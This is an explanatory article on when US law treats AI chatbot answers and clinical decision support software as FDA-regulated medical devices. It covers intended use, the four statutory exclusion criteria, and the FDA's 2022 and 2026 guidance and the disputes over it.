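# When an AI Answer Becomes a Regulated Medical Recommendation

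## What makes software a medical device?

In the United States, software that gives medical advice can legally be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates under the same statute as pacemakers and X-ray machines. Much other health software is not a device, and the FDA does not regulate it. Chatbots are hard to classify because one product can answer the same medical question in very different ways.

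A 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that for two days his chest has felt tight whenever he climbs stairs, and asks what it could be. The chatbot might give general information, explaining that tightness on exertion has several possible causes, including muscle strain, acid reflux and poor blood flow to the heart, and that doctors usually tell them apart with a heart tracing and blood tests. Or it might reply that he probably has unstable angina, should chew an aspirin and should go to an emergency department now. The second reply may well be better advice, but it makes his safety depend more on the software being right. With only general information, he still has to decide what to do and will probably ask someone. If he has been given a diagnosis and an instruction, and he also has a bleeding ulcer, which aspirin can make worse, there is little to stop the error from harming him.

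The FDA drew much the same contrast in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content patterned on the data they learned from). According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a note on the paper by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency ranks risk on two scales: how independently the software directs or takes action, and how much harm follows when someone relies on a wrong output. Giving a non-directive score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event sits lower on the first scale than telling a patient to seek emergency care. The scales grade a function's risk, but they do not settle whether the function is a device at all, as the law firm Covington noted in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical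 Devices* (2026); that depends on the statute.

### The statutory definition

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) reproduces, defines a medical device. The definition covers instruments, machines, implants, test reagents and similar articles, along with their parts and accessories. For software, the deciding factor is whether it is intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or in affecting the structure or a function of the body. A device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized, which excludes most drugs.

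In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which also excluded certain software from the definition through a list in section 520(o). The exclusions include software for the administration of a health care facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and decision support for clinicians that meets four criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can return an excluded function to device status by a final order, after a comment period, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

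The definition depends on a product's intended use, not on its technology or accuracy. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a phone app that switches on a small light. The app is not a device if its maker intends it to light up objects in general, but the same code falls under device law if the maker promotes it to doctors as a lamp for examining patients, because its intended use is then similar to that of an ophthalmoscope.

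### What counts as evidence of intended use

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, explains how to establish that intention. The current version in the government's online code, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. "Objective" means that neither the maker's private thoughts nor its own account of them decides the matter. In one criminal case over prescription ingredients that a website sold "for research only", the judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

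The most familiar evidence of a product's purpose is what its maker claims in labels, advertisements and conversation. Even a name can count. When the FDA revised the regulation in 2021, it gave the invented example of a device called "CardioCalm". Design can also be evidence. If a maker describes a stent as suitable for one part of the body but sizes it for another, the size is evidence of its real purpose. Software makers can also build in a medical function and lock it. The FDA may not review the locked function, but the maker must obtain any permission it needs before unlocking it.

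Courts also infer intended use from the circumstances of sale. In 1992 a glove manufacturer told a federal court in Puerto Rico that it did not intend its latex gloves for medical procedures. The court found otherwise, partly because the only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use. In 2001 another court considered people accused of selling balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot of a rock concert. It reasoned that such sellers would need no label or advertisement because the setting made the product's purpose clear to buyers. Disclaimers have done little to protect sellers in these cases. A jury convicted sellers of synthetic marijuana even though they had marked it "not for human consumption". A chatbot maker's terms of use and marketing are therefore evidence of intended use, but they are not conclusive.

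Industry lawyers dislike how far this reaches. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) argues that the revision replaced a test based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless" one, in which any relevant evidence may count but nobody has explained what makes evidence relevant. The FDA replied to similar complaints that it had read the law this way for decades, and that a claims-only test would let sellers escape regulation by staying silent or lying. Most of the case law favors the agency, but the Supreme Court left the question open in 2000, when only the four dissenting justices endorsed the FDA's view. Many of the agency's best cases involve sellers who were hiding something, which makes those cases less useful against a company that openly sells a product for every purpose and knows that some of those purposes are medical.

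### What a maker's knowledge proves

Companies usually learn how people use their products. Under 801.4, that knowledge can be evidence of intent, even if the company has neither labeled nor advertised the product for that use. The one exception is that the FDA will not treat a firm as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. Doctors may use authorized devices for unauthorized purposes when they judge it right for a patient, and without the exception every such use could create a legal problem for the manufacturer.

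The exception covers only devices that the FDA has already approved, cleared, otherwise authorized or exempted from review. In a note to the 2021 rule, the FDA added that its position does not extend to products with no lawful medical use on the market. The exception also refers only to use by health care providers, not patients. A general-purpose chatbot, meaning one that its maker offers for all kinds of questions and does not market for a medical purpose, does not meet the first condition, and much of its medical use does not meet the second.

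A company's knowledge that many users ask its chatbot about their symptoms would not necessarily make the chatbot a device. Under the regulation, knowledge of actual use "may" show intent, and the FDA weighs each case on its facts. The FDA says that a single piece of evidence is sometimes enough and that other cases take several together. How much weight to give the company's knowledge is an open question.

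### One product, several functions

The FDA classifies each software function (each distinct thing the software does) rather than the product as a whole, regardless of platform. Under its 2022 policy, software that reads heart tracings to find irregularities is a device whether it runs on a phone or a desktop computer. The phone's manufacturer does not become a device manufacturer unless it markets the phone for medical use. Cloud hosts, app stores and suppliers of software development kits are not device manufacturers either.

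One product can therefore have functions with different legal statuses. A hospital assistant might draft insurance requests, retrieve treatment guidelines for a doctor and measure a suspicious nodule on a CT scan. The insurance drafting is administrative, so section 520(o) excludes it. The guideline retrieval is not a device function if it meets the four criteria for clinicians' decision support. The nodule measurement is a device function because it analyzes a medical image. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's main guidance on this boundary, expressly allows for such combinations. When the FDA reviews the device function, it may consider how the other functions affect it, but it does not regulate those functions as devices.

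The same logic explains who is responsible when one company builds a product on another company's AI. Many medical products now run on a foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, observes that foundation models generally have no medical purpose of their own, but that a product using one for a medical purpose may be a device. Covington reports that the 2026 discussion paper takes the same approach, in which the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and the FDA does not judge the foundation model itself. The model's developer is then in roughly the same position as the phone maker. The comparison weakens if that developer also runs a public chatbot on the same model because, unlike a phone, a chatbot can offer a diagnosis.

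### What device status brings

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a product reaches the market. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. The maker of a low- to moderate-risk device usually files a 510(k) notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. If the FDA agrees, it grants a clearance. If no comparable product exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the agency to classify a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes. The FDA expects generative AI to lead to new intended uses, such as diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, and new uses go through De Novo or premarket approval.

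Besides going through any FDA review, device manufacturers generally must register with the agency, list their devices, run a quality system that covers both design and production, and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. Under device law, none of these requirements apply to a company whose software is not a device.

### Statute, regulation, guidance and discretion

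The rules on this subject differ in legal force. Sections 201(h) and 520(o) are statutory, so they bind both companies and the FDA, and only Congress can amend them. The FDA wrote 21 CFR 801.4, a regulation that is also binding, after publishing a proposal and answering public comments.

FDA guidance is not legally binding. It sets out the agency's current thinking, and a company may take a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute and the regulations. The word "should" in a guidance document marks a recommendation. Companies still follow guidance closely because it shows how the agency that would bring a case against them interprets the law. Guidance can also change quickly. The FDA issued its current guidance on decision support on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued 23 days earlier. The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative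 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has even less authority. On its web page for the paper, the agency says the paper does not change policy and leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers.

Under enforcement discretion, a product meets the definition of a device, or may meet it, but the FDA announces that it does not intend to enforce the requirements, usually because the risk is low. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a current example, software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, such as one particular approved drug to consider. Since January 2026 the FDA has declined to enforce device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For the maker this feels much like being unregulated, except that the FDA has only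 stated its present intentions and can revise them without going to Congress.

### Language models and the idea of a fixed purpose

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Users can type anything. Because the output reflects probabilities, the same question may get a different answer when asked again, and some answers will be fluent but false (hallucinations).

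Device law developed around products whose purpose the maker settles before sale. Generative AI can depart from that purpose, as the FDA illustrated with an app that looks up interactions between herbs and drugs. In the conventional version, the user enters an herb and a drug, and the app reports any interactions found in the literature. The FDA generally exercises enforcement discretion over such software. A generative AI version with the same stated purpose but too few controls might also direct the patient to a different combination as treatment, which is a device function the maker never announced. The FDA's second example was a tool that summarizes a medical visit and hallucinates a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is concerned the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test beforehand.

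The FDA evaluates software function by function, which also assumes that one can tell where one function ends and the next begins. A chatbot has a single text box. The same model could give both replies to the man with the tight chest on the same afternoon, with no change in its label, design or marketing. The instruction to take aspirin might then be a lapse in a tool for general information, or it might be evidence that the tool is intended to give such instructions. Section 801.4 does not specify how many such answers would justify moving from the first reading to the second.

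## Which decision support for clinicians is left unregulated?

Intended use is easier to establish when a company sells software to doctors to help with diagnosis or treatment. Such software fits the general definition of a device, so it stays unregulated only if an exclusion applies. The relevant exclusion in the list Congress passed in 2016 is section 520(o)(1)(E). It covers some clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives information or recommendations to help someone decide on a patient's care.

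### The four criteria

The FDA divides the provision into four criteria. In plain words, the exclusion covers a software function if its maker:

1. does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood, tissue or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body;
2. intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about a patient or general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
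3. intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition; and
4. intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA calls a function that meets all four criteria "Non-Device CDS." A function that misses one is not excluded, so the general definition of a device applies, and software that helps with diagnosis usually meets that definition. Software that scans retinas to control entry to a building analyzes images of the body, but the FDA does not treat it as a device because it has no medical purpose.

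The full text, in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, puts the bar on images and signals first, in a clause that begins with "unless". The other three conditions follow as purposes joined by "and". Whether a function qualifies therefore depends largely on the kind of data the software receives, because analyzing a medical image disqualifies it, while analyzing medical information helps it qualify.

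### Limits on the exclusion

The FDA can still regulate software that meets all four criteria if it also meets the legal test for Class III, the highest-risk class of device, or is used in making and transfusing blood products.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also return an excluded function to device status, but must first publish a proposed order with the supporting evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far its maker means it to support a clinician's judgment, whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, and who will use the software and where. The Food and Drug Law Institute article *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software* calls the language that reserves these powers "broadly worded".

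The FDA can more easily widen or narrow the exclusion in practice by reinterpreting the criteria in guidance. This requires no finding of likely harm, and in January 2026 the agency did it without asking for comments first.

### How the guidance developed

The FDA published a draft guidance on the exclusion in December 2017 and a revised draft in September 2019, which drew 67 sets of comments. Some commenters wanted the agency to explain how a signal differs from medical information. The final guidance of September 2022 offered an explanation and dropped the 2019 draft's proposal for enforcement discretion over some decision support that remained a device. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 text with a more permissive one. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) called the lack of public comment unusual for changes of that size. The revision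 moved the FDA's concern about time-critical decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but left a reference to it under Criterion 3. An article in the National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight, and the FDA deleted the reference in the corrected version of 29 January. The criteria themselves have not changed, as an official stressed at a March 2026 town hall (transcript: FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

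### Photographs and scans

Criteria 1 and 2 both concern the software's inputs. The FDA's term "medical image" covers X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, as well as other pictures taken for a medical purpose, such as pathology slides. It also covers images taken for other reasons if software analyzes them for a medical purpose, so a holiday snapshot becomes a medical image when someone uses software to assess a mole in it. At a 2022 webinar, an FDA official said that software that uses a smartphone picture to judge whether a mole is malignant would not qualify for the exclusion.

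Suppose a family doctor photographs a patient's rash and asks a language model what it might be. The model must analyze a medical image, so the function fails Criterion 1. If the doctor instead types that the patient has had itchy, scaly patches on both elbows for three months, the input is a description of symptoms, which the FDA counts as medical information. The model might give the same answer both times, but in the typed version it works from what the doctor found by examining the skin.

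A developer could not avoid the rule by having one model describe the photograph and another suggest diagnoses from the description, because the FDA assesses each function separately and the first model would still be analyzing a medical image.

Criterion 1 depends on what the maker intends, so a general-purpose chatbot that accepts any kind of picture raises the same difficulty about intended use as one that accepts any kind of question. A company that sells dermatologists a diagnostic assistant with a photo-upload button would find it much harder to argue that the product isn't intended to analyze medical images.

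### Signals, patterns and single results

A signal, as the FDA uses the term, typically comes from a laboratory test or from a system that measures something about the body for a medical purpose. In a potassium test, for example, the instrument may produce an electrochemical response, which software converts into a number. That software fails Criterion 1, but another program can use the number as medical information.

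A pattern consists of multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, such as the waveform of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a heart tracing) or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. The FDA also counts genetic sequences as patterns, because sequencing machines derive them from fluorescent signals on tagged DNA. It includes files that list only a patient's genetic variants.

The FDA's examples include several pairs in which the same medical fact can reach the software in either form:

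| Subject | Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | A radiologist's written report | The scan |
| Heart rhythm | An ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation | The ECG waveform |
| Blood glucose | One laboratory value, such as 95 mg/dL | Continuous glucose monitor readings |
| Potassium | A value in the patient's record | The test instrument's electrochemical response |
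| Lung cancer genetics | The result of an FDA-authorized mutation test, which a clinician enters | A variant file from a sequencing machine |

In the middle column, a clinician or a test has turned the raw data into a finding before the decision support software receives it. The finding can also come from separate, legally marketed image-analysis software. Results from medical devices generally count as medical information only if the clinician uses them according to the device's FDA-required labeling.

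A doctor who pastes the words "atrial fibrillation" from an ECG report into a language model is therefore supplying medical information. Attaching a picture of the tracing is different because the model has to interpret the waveform. The guidance does not address a photograph of a printed laboratory report. The photograph is also an image, but the software needs only the text in it, so it would make sense to treat the contents as medical information.

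Sound can also count as a signal. At the March 2026 town hall, someone asked about software that analyzes a short voice recording to make recommendations about mental illness, using a method that a peer-reviewed study had validated. The FDA official said it would probably fail both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2. Dictating a patient's symptoms should be different, because the software then uses only the words.

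### When repeated measurements become a pattern

One blood pressure reading is medical information and a continuous recording is a pattern, but clinicians often have something in between. When a participant in the 2022 webinar asked where the boundary lay, an FDA official said there was no single cutoff and offered a rule of thumb based on what clinicians might tell each other in a hallway. A clinician would naturally mention that a patient's blood pressure was rising, but would be less likely to go through hundreds or thousands of readings. The 2026 revision added that separate point-in-time measurements, such as routine vital signs from different visits, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. Gonzalez and Newberger consider this more a clarification than a change.

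The FDA's examples show roughly where medical information ends and a pattern begins. The FDA treats glucose readings every 30 minutes as a pattern, along with hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements. It treats daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings from a wearable product as medical information, along with a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results. The interval between measurements seems to matter more than their number. The FDA considers five consecutive gaps between heartbeats, which take only a few seconds to record, a pattern because of the sampling frequency.

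The example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is harder to reconcile with the rule of thumb. Doctors routinely tell each other that a patient's troponin is rising, yet the FDA treats a series of troponin results over 24 hours as a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. A doctor who pasted three such results into a chatbot and asked for that estimate would probably not guess that this input could make the function a medical device.

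### Why cautious wording does not help

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input, not the form of its answer. One of the FDA's examples is software that analyzes an abnormality in an image and gives the clinician a prioritized list of possible diagnoses. This software is a device solely because of its input. The FDA normally accepts a prioritized list as a recommendation under Criterion 3, and it does not say that this software fails Criterion 3 or 4.

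The same is true of software that takes a patient's genetic variant file and recommends FDA-approved treatments. An FDA official said in 2022 that this function meets Criterion 3 but is still a device, because software must meet all four criteria to be Non-Device CDS. Software with much the same output, identifying approved lung cancer drugs, can be Non-Device CDS if a clinician instead enters the result of an authorized mutation test and the software also meets Criterion 4.

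For the doctor with the photograph of a rash, it therefore makes no difference whether the model names one disease or lists five possibilities and suggests a referral to a dermatologist. The FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations does not cover this case either, because the function must still meet the other criteria. The FDA extends that discretion to software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the patient's diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses and preferences. If the software also analyzes a PET scan (a scan that uses a radioactive tracer), the FDA will enforce device requirements. Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute this difference to Criterion 1 alone in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for the March town hall.

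The FDA points out that it has regulated software that analyzes such data as a device for many years. According to the law firm Crowell's note *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency's August 2026 discussion paper also considers a higher risk rating for laboratory test, measurement and signal-processing functions, even when their output is non-directive, because users often cannot verify the basis for it. This is a good reason for caution about a genetic variant file, which few clinicians could interpret unaided. It is less persuasive for the rash, since the doctor can look at the patient's skin and disagree with the software, but Criterion 1 treats both inputs the same way.

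### Medical information and accepted sources

Patient information such as symptoms, demographics, discharge summaries and certain test results can meet Criterion 2. In 2022 the FDA defined medical information about a patient as the kind of information that clinicians normally exchange with one another or with patients when making a clinical decision. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the scope of this definition was unclear. Under the 2026 text, information that clinicians do not commonly discuss can still qualify if it is understandable in context and "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care.

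Such sources reflect knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts and that scientific evidence supports. The FDA's examples include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, consensus documents and medical textbooks. Medical information that is not about a particular patient must meet a similar standard of accuracy, reliability and completeness.

In the guidance's list of devices, every function that fails Criterion 1 also fails Criterion 2. Criterion 2 goes further by also requiring information to come from accepted sources. For example, software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis without using the image can benefit from enforcement discretion, but not if it "utilizes" information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. Faruq and Deoras list this case as a failure of Criterion 2 only.

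This could matter a great deal for language models. A tool that retrieves a current practice guideline and answers from it uses an accepted source. A model that answers from its training has learned from textbooks and journals, but perhaps also from web forums and advertisements, and it is hard to establish which of them shaped a given answer. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and Covington notes that it leaves open how the FDA will treat novel data sources and proprietary algorithms. A typed question presents little difficulty if only the material the clinician supplies counts as input, but if the training text counts too, many models might fail Criterion 2 whatever the clinician types. The word "utilizes" in the radiology example is broad enough to support the stricter reading, but the FDA has not said that it applies to training data.

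A function can be regulated even when its inputs are acceptable. Suppose the man with the tight chest sees a doctor, who enters the findings from his written ECG report and his cardiac enzyme results into software that identifies possible heart attacks. In the FDA's example of such software, these inputs satisfy Criteria 1 and 2, but the software is still a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

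## What separates a recommendation from a directive?

Software that works only from acceptable inputs can still be a device because of what it tells the clinician. Criterion 3 covers software whose maker intends it for "supporting or providing recommendations" to a health care professional, but the statute does not define "recommendation". The FDA distinguishes recommendations from directives, which it describes as specific outputs that replace or direct the clinician's judgment. If a doctor asks which drug might lower a patient's cholesterol, software that lists several suitable drugs is making recommendations, while software that names only one may be giving a directive, even if it words the answer politely.

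### How the FDA reads Criterion 3

The FDA explained at its March 2026 town hall that, to meet Criterion 3, software must give a clinician information and options that "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision. It must not provide a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment "output or directive", and its maker must not intend it to replace the clinician's judgment. Software that advises patients fails Criterion 3 because the criterion covers only advice to professionals.

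The word "influence" allows software to favor one course over another. The FDA accepts lists of options, prioritized lists, and lists of possible next steps. Its examples include software that ranks treatments for a patient's glaucoma or diagnostic tests for a set of symptoms. A ranked list shows which option the software puts first, and a busy doctor may take it, but the doctor can still see the alternatives.

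It is harder to tell what makes an output too specific. Software can be too specific without issuing an order, since a single diagnosis can be enough. Yet the FDA accepts several functions that give a single specific message. Software may tell a clinician that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta blocker, advise canceling a duplicate test, or give a reminder that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. In January 2026 the agency added software that tells a clinician that a patient belongs to the population for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved.

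The FDA does not explain why these messages are not specific outputs. This may be because each applies a published rule, such as a drug label or a screening guideline, to a fact in the patient's record. The chemotherapy software reports that the patient matches the label, but it does not compare that drug with others. On this view, software gives a directive when it, rather than the clinician, chooses among the possible courses of action. That would fit most of the FDA's examples, although the agency has not stated the rule this way.

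### Single answers and risk scores in 2022 and 2026

The 2022 guidance applied Criterion 3 strictly. As Gonzalez and Newberger recount, it clearly treated software as a device if the software gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list. The guidance also treated a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, or a probability or score for the patient's risk of a particular disease, as a specific output.

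Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) points out that risk scores could have been unregulated or subject to enforcement discretion under the 2019 draft, depending on the circumstances. One of the draft's examples was a machine learning algorithm that identified hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who had an increased risk of cardiovascular events after surgery. The FDA said this would be Non-Device CDS if the clinician could see the algorithm's logic, inputs and criteria for risk. Under the 2022 text, a risk score would fail Criterion 3 even if the maker explained it well.

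Oddly, the stricter rule let a software maker avoid regulation by withholding a number that might have helped a clinician judge the software's suggestion. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an October 2022 client note from the law firm King & Spalding, describes software that the FDA still left unregulated. It looked at a woman's family history, earlier mammograms and BRCA1 status (some mutations in the BRCA1 gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer) and suggested that her clinician consider more frequent mammograms. The software had in effect identified a high-risk patient, but it would have been a device only if it had displayed her risk as a number.

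According to Covington, the rule on single answers seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. A developer could then add inferior treatments to the list or accept having its software regulated as a device.

In January 2026 the FDA deleted the sentence on risk scores and the wording about a single selected output. It kept the rule that a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3, but added enforcement discretion for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. When asked at the town hall how this applied to software that gives a single risk score, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said the agency would exercise discretion where "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate".

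Deoras's version of the test is slightly different and should be easier to satisfy, because it requires only that giving one score be appropriate. With a treatment, one can also ask whether any other treatment would be suitable. A probability has no such alternatives, since nobody offers a patient a choice of risks.

Criterion 3 still matters by itself when software gives a clinician one answer although several would be appropriate, such as when it picks one blood pressure drug for a patient who could equally well take any of three. The FDA has not illustrated this case. Its guidance describes 32 device functions, and every one that fails Criterion 3 also fails at least one other criterion, usually because it analyzes an image or signal or supports an urgent decision.

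### The paired examples

To explain the new policy, the FDA describes seven functions that it intends to leave alone and sets each beside one or two close variants that it will regulate. Two of the seven are the treatment plan for cognitive impairment and the summary of a radiologist's findings, which the discussion of inputs covered. The FDA's slides give these reasons for regulating the variants of the other five:

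| Left alone | Regulated variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Fails Criteria 1 and 2 |
| The same prediction | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections | Fails Criterion 1 |
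| Gives several possible diagnoses, or one if the alternatives are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | Fails Criterion 1 and directs the clinician's judgment |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after trauma or in another emergency | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Fails Criterion 4 |

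The FDA assumes that every function in the left column has one clinically appropriate output and fails only Criterion 3. In most rows, the regulated version is no more specific than the function beside it. The antibiotic software names one drug whether or not it uses spectroscopy, which measures how a sample interacts with light. Both versions of the back pain software recommend a pathway, but a patient with a recent injury may need treatment before the clinician has time to check the advice. The examples therefore show how the other criteria limit the FDA's discretion, but little about what makes an output a directive.

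The cardiovascular example left Gonzalez and Newberger unsure what time frame would be acceptable for a prediction. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Cooley interpreted the regulated group as including recommendations that need an immediate response, for example within 24 hours. At the town hall, Deoras said that software does not necessarily fail Criterion 4 just because the harm it predicts may occur within 24 hours. The result depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

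Another FDA example is hard to reconcile with this one. The guidance still lists software as a device if it predicts hospitalization for heart failure from medical information such as daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings. Such a hospitalization is a cardiovascular event, and the FDA gives no time frame for the prediction. The FDA says the software supports time-critical decisions, so the difference is presumably how quickly the clinician would have to act.

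The diagnostic example is the closest to how a doctor might use a language model. The doctor enters symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and the software returns a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain them. Such a list normally meets Criterion 3. If the software gives only one diagnosis because it rates the alternatives as highly improbable, it relies on the FDA's discretion instead. The same product could therefore have a different legal status from one patient to the next, and the doctor would see only a shorter list.

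The variant of this example gives a definitive diagnosis instead of a differential one, and it also works from images or signals. Deoras cited both as reasons for regulation, but the images or signals would have been enough. The two examples therefore don't establish whether software that gives a definitive diagnosis from typed symptoms alone would be regulated.

### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

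*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge this, and Covington found no definition for developers to apply. The phrase "highly improbable" helps somewhat with diagnoses but not with treatments.

On a strict interpretation, only one option is appropriate if no competent clinician would choose another. Few products could then confidently rely on the discretion, and some of the FDA's own examples might not qualify. The back pain software chooses between pathways such as conservative management and referral to a surgical specialist, and two competent doctors could easily disagree about a patient with chronic pain. Often more than one antibiotic would work, too. On a looser interpretation, one option need only be clearly the best or a guideline's first choice. Nearly any product designed to find the best treatment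 might then qualify, and Criterion 3 would rarely lead to regulation by itself. The words "only one option" favor the strict interpretation, but the examples seem to favor the looser one.

In practice the maker decides first, because a product under enforcement discretion does not go through FDA review before sale. A maker who is unsure can ask the agency. Deoras mentioned two ways to do this: a 513(g) request to find out how the FDA would classify a product, and a Q-Submission to get feedback on a planned one.

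If a program follows fixed rules, its maker can have doctors check in advance each point at which it names a single treatment. This is harder with a language model, because the number of options it gives can change from one answer to the next. Suppose three antibiotics would normally suit an infection, but the patient is allergic to one and takes a medicine that interacts dangerously with another. The model is right to name only the third. If the interaction is actually trivial and the model has overstated it, the model has left out a suitable drug, but the doctor sees a single drug in both cases.

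The product's claim to enforcement discretion therefore depends partly on the accuracy of a judgment that the FDA has not tested. A developer could reduce the problem by making the model show which options it rejected and why. The doctor might then notice a mistake, and the output would look more like the lists that meet Criterion 3.

### What it means to remain a device

A maker can lose enforcement discretion more easily than a statutory exclusion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the FDA can withdraw its discretion from one product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary for safety and effectiveness. To regulate a function that meets all four criteria, the FDA would generally need an order from the Secretary or a new reading of the criteria.

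Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA had not simply accepted single outputs under Criterion 3. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) asks how durable the policy will be across administrations. The FDA dropped a similar policy in 2022, when its final guidance left out the enforcement discretion proposed in the 2019 draft. A National Law Review article at the time warned that many products in this "grey area" might become subject to FDA oversight. A reversal now may be more disruptive because companies have more reason to rely on final guidance than they had to rely on a draft.

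If the FDA did withdraw its discretion, a company whose software recommends one antibiotic might be able to show a ranked list instead. A company that sells a risk score would have a harder choice, because the score is its product. It could seek clearance, or hide the score and list follow-up options, as the mammogram software did under the 2022 text.

### The dispute over the FDA's authority

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had no power to impose these conditions. King & Spalding based its argument on the text of the statute. It said Congress asked only whether software supports or provides recommendations to a clinician about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and did not exclude risk scores, urgent recommendations or recommendations that come one at a time. The firm had already considered the 2019 draft's distinction between software that "informs" a decision and software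 that "drives" it unjustified. It thought the final text reworded that distinction and added further conditions. The firm saw good grounds for a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make rules. It hoped that industry would bring one, and mentioned its own success in such lawsuits.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA on 6 February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*, the coalition includes makers of regulated devices and developers whose software has traditionally been unregulated. MedTech Dive reports that the coalition wanted the FDA to confirm that unregulated software can recommend a single diagnosis or course of treatment.

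The coalition's main argument was about the boundary between regulating products and regulating doctors. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) describes the coalition's position that software should be exempt from device regulation if it is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions. Any mistake a doctor then makes falls under the practice of medicine, which state medical boards oversee. On this view, the number of options on the screen is irrelevant, because a clinician who can see why the software suggests a drug can reject the suggestion even if it is the only one.

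Bradley Merrill Thompson, who wrote the petition, was still waiting for a decision six months later. After examining how long the FDA takes to answer such petitions, he wrote on the site of his law firm, Epstein Becker Green, "I may well die before I hear back". Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition, based on the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

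The most prominent critic of the FDA's 2022 guidance in Congress was Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation. In April 2024 he wrote to the FDA commissioner that the agency had ignored Congress and expanded its authority without identifying a likelihood of serious harm. He also objected to the use of guidance instead of a formal rule, and asked what evidence the agency had on clinicians' tendency to defer to software. He repeated the legal criticism as committee chair in February 2026. The Senate HELP Committee's *Patients and Families First* states that the 2022 guidance conflicted with the statutory definitions. Its only comment on the new version is that the FDA should stay within the bounds Congress set.

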